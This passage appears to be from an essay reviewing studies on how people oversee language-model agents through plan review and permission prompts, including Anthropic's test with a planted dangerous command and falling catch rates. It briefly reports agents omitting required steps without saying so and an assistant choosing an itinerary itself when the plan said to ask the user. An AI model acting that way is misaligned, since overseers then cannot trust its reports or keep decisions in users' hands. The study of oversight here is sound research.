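A language model has no explicit list of constraints for a reviewer to inspect. The student in the fishing-boat example could tell from the agent's reasons that it had ignored noise, but she could not safely draw that conclusion from a language model's reasons. Those reasons are also generated text, so they can omit factors that influenced the plan or include factors that did not.

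A plan can also leave something out because the model overlooked part of the request or because the user never mentioned it. Suppose someone asks for a plan for a team lunch for eight, near the office, at under £20 a head. If the plan ignores the price limit, anyone can find the model's error by comparing the plan with the request. But if one of the eight uses a wheelchair, which the request didn't mention, and the plan picks a restaurant up two flights of stairs, only someone who knows the group can spot the problem. Both plans would look equally finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) treats oversight as a way to bring in the user's context and preferences as well as to fix errors.

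*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes one company's test of an agent that plans how to reproduce published research. In 4 of 40 first drafts, the plan left out a mechanism that the source material required and didn't acknowledge the omission. The agent then proposed changes to its own planning instructions, which a person reviewed and approved, and the count fell to zero. But earlier failures with the same 40 inputs had guided the changes, and zero in 40 is compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 9%. Better instructions also can't tell an agent about a need that nobody wrote down.

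Much of the earlier account of brittleness also applies to language models. They can give poor answers without warning, and their designers cannot anticipate every situation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that because developers build agents to be flexible, nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures. The part about deliberate simplification applies less well, because no one decided what the language model would overlook, although developers do choose the tools and rules around it.

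The definition of a poor plan fits language models' plans less well. A route planner's poor plan met every condition in its model, but a language model's plan can break a condition that the user typed in. However, a language model's plan might also include an unprompted warning that forecasts are unreliable, which the 1994 flight planner could not produce.

### An assistant that plans before it acts

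*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examines what people add to such plans. The researchers recruited 347 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed the results of 248 after excluding people who failed attention checks or produced unusually many poor plans. Each participant worked through six everyday tasks, from setting alarms to planning a trip to Japan. An assistant built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 wrote a numbered plan for each task, then turned each main step into a single action in a simulated environment.

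About half the participants could edit the plan before it ran. Independently of that, about half could supervise the run by approving, correcting or replacing each action. This created four groups of 60 to 64 people. Participants earned an extra £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

The errors were the model's own. The researchers chose three tasks for which it had written a flawed plan and three for which it had written a correct one. The flawed plans were all for the tasks that people in a preliminary test had considered riskier, so participants had some extra reason to be careful with them.

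In one of these tasks, the user wants to make two currency transactions: buy 10,000 euros with dollars, and sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan has this outline:

1. Log in to the account.
2. Conduct foreign exchange transactions.
   - 2.1 Buy euros.
   - 2.2 Sell US dollars.

The steps under 2.1 and 2.2 give the amounts and confirm each transaction. A reader who compares the plan with the request will find everything there, but the assistant performs only one action per main step, as the tutorial explained. It logs in, buys the euros and stops without selling the dollars. To fix the plan, the user has to move the sale out of step 2 and into a new step 3.

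This flaw is a mismatch between the plan and the program that carries it out. To catch it, the reviewer needs to know something about the software, much as a pilot using the 1994 test bed needed to know that its route search treated the forecast as certain.

The currency task never succeeded when people could not edit the plan, even if they supervised the run, because at that stage they could no longer add a step. When they could edit the plan, both transactions went through for 10% of those who left the run to the assistant and 13% of those who supervised it.

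Editing also damaged sound plans. The alarm plan was correct as written, and the assistant set the alarms correctly for about 92% of the people who couldn't edit it but only 79% of those who could. That loss was about as large as the gain on the currency task. Across all six tasks, average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale, and editing did not significantly improve the results overall.

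### Trust in a plan that looks right

He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. Participants who could not edit the plans all judged the same six, so their answers come close to a catch rate and a false rejection rate. The table gives the range across the two groups that could not edit, and how often the assistant succeeded working entirely alone.

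| Task | Researchers' rating of the plan | Did not trust the plan | Correct results without human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 11–20% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Alarms | Correct | 3–6% | 95% |
| Flights | Correct | 13–16% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 19% | 6% |

On average, participants distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the correct ones. By the researchers' ratings, they could not tell the two apart (d′ = 0).

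The ratings don't quite match the question, though. The credit card plan was flawed because it lacked a step to look up the full card number, yet it usually led to a correct result. The plan for Japan was correct but nearly always went wrong when the assistant carried it out, so someone who distrusted it gave a good answer to the question but was still counted as mistaken. Even when the tasks are grouped by how they turned out, the participants do little better. They distrusted 14% of the plans that failed more often than not and 12% of the others.

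Letting people edit plans did not significantly improve how well their trust matched the plans' quality, and on the alarm task it made the match worse. People who could edit were less confident in the planning and found the work more demanding and frustrating, but their lower confidence did not help them pick out the flawed plans.

He and colleagues think the plans' clear structure and coverage of the request misled people. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare the plans with clumsily written versions of them. As with the pilots, calling this overreliance would not identify what people failed to check, which in the currency task was the rule about one action per step.

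Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) had three OpenAI models write 200 plans each. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that software could not read, GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced five. Most of the faults were in how steps connected or passed information. A stronger model should leave a reviewer with fewer broken plans, but these counts don't measure whether the plans met needs that the user left unstated. Reviewers who rarely see a faulty plan may also become less ready to object, as the calculation for unmanned vehicles suggested.

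### Asking people to question the plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether making people think about a plan helps them find its errors. Their 214 participants reviewed five plans for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes, along with the draft produced from each plan. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the plans and the drafts. The researchers had it put a wrong step in one plan, leave an essential step out of another and add irrelevant steps to a third.

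Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then chose a step and identified what the AI had assumed when writing it. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers compared with the known errors.

People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who did the what-if exercise accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the control group. The raw results therefore don't establish that examining assumptions is better than doing nothing, although the abstract presents it as reducing overreliance.

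A second analysis, which adjusts for differences among participants and tasks, gives the opposite result. Accuracy was 33% for people who examined assumptions, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. In this analysis flawed plans were easier to judge than sound ones, but in the raw results they were harder. Both contradictions would disappear if the analysis had accidentally swapped right and wrong judgements. People who examined assumptions would then have been significantly more accurate than the control group. The paper reports no such mistake and describes the two analyses as consistent, so it is unclear whether examining assumptions helped or did harm.

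Interviews with 12 other people show more clearly how such an exercise could work. Seven of them opened the source material only after the plan and draft were on the screen, so they began with a finished answer, like the pilots who got the automatic suggestion. Both exercises led people to return to the source material. One participant, unsure how to start checking a draft, looked at the assumptions behind a step and realised that the AI seemed to rely on information the task had not supplied.

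GPT-4o wrote the assumptions that people could choose from, so a consideration the model had missed would probably not be on the list. The lists of reasons in the unmanned-vehicle studies had the same limit. Participants in this exercise could also enter their own assumptions.

Software developers often get involved before the plan is finished. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that they revise plans together with the agent and give it parts of a solution in advance, to steer it away from problems they expect. In this they resemble the technologist who worked out her own view before a program commented on it. The paper doesn't measure what developers catch, however.

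A controlled study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined a later stage, when an agent is already writing code. Its 36 participants were confident in their oversight but missed defects that produced no visible failure. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. Rerunning a program's existing tests, for example, would be a generic check. Giving the program an empty file because the plan never mentions empty files would test for a particular fault. Pilot A9's recheck of the turbulence was also a generic check.

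### What approval records from deployed agents show

Companies that run agents record far more decisions than any experiment does. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on the user's computer. It can ask permission before each action and can also present a plan for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

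As with the airlines' acceptance rates, nobody judged independently which proposals were bad, so these figures don't establish that people read the plans but approve the command prompts without reading them. Most commands are probably harmless, so a perfect reviewer might also approve 97% of them. Only some of the rejected plans are catches, since a user may reject a plan because it contains an error, because it reminded them of a requirement they forgot to mention, or because they changed their mind.

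Anthropic also measured detection directly by replacing one permission prompt in each session of a coding study with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That is a much lower catch rate than the 60% among the pilots in Case 3, even though the command was plainly dangerous and the pilots' route was only doubtful. But the testers may have taken less care than usual because they were working in a practice environment, where a bad command could not damage their own projects. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so an independent replication would be valuable.

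Fatigue or habit probably explains part of the fall from 17% to 5%. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the testers who got through more than 50 prompts were those who approved quickly, some of the fall comes from which testers remained. An experiment could separate the two explanations by randomly varying the position of the dangerous command and counting everyone assigned to each position.

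Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, users with at least 750 sessions do so in over 40% of sessions, while the rate at which people interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%.

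Experienced users may therefore be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of approving every action. They may also be giving the agent harder tasks that need more correction. A user who interrupts the agent or rejects a plan may have caught a real error, raised a false alarm or changed their mind, and the record doesn't include errors that nobody noticed.

### How the conditions differ from the flight-planning studies

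The pilots in the 1994 study were experienced professionals reviewing plans of a kind they knew from work. Participants in the study by He and colleagues needed only proficient English and a good record on Prolific. They were familiar with alarms and flight bookings, but had learned only that day how the assistant carried out its plans. An experienced user might have spotted the problem in the currency plan at once.

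Ordinary users have an advantage over the participants in both experiments because they know their own unstated needs. The participants had no such needs, since they judged plans against a written task for an imaginary person or organisation. Someone organising a team lunch, for example, knows that a colleague uses a wheelchair, even if they forgot to tell the planner. People might notice that a plan overlooks this far more often than participants noticed the missing currency sale, particularly if the plan names a restaurant they know has stairs. The experiments measured how well people find errors in the plan itself, and it remains unknown how often users notice that a plan omits a requirement they forgot to state.

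The number of approvals differs even more. Each pilot judged four flights in about an hour and a half, whereas Anthropic writes that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts. These developers have much less time for each decision, and nearly all of the proposals are safe.

One way to reduce the load on reviewers is to send them only some of the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much review a system will need.

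An agent may also do a lot of work before anyone checks it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's data, the typical stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A flight crew can still turn away from a storm, but a user may be unable to reverse a payment that an agent has sent or recover a file it has deleted.

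Approving a plan also determines less of the outcome than approving a route does, because the agent interprets each step again when it carries it out. He et al. examined 717 cases with a high-quality plan, and 235 of them still ended in a wrong result. The plan for the trip to Japan called for the assistant to show the user several itineraries and ask for a choice. When the assistant worked alone, it made the choice itself, usually picking an itinerary that did not fit the request. When a person supervised each action, the share of correct trips rose from at most 6% to between 22% and 23%.
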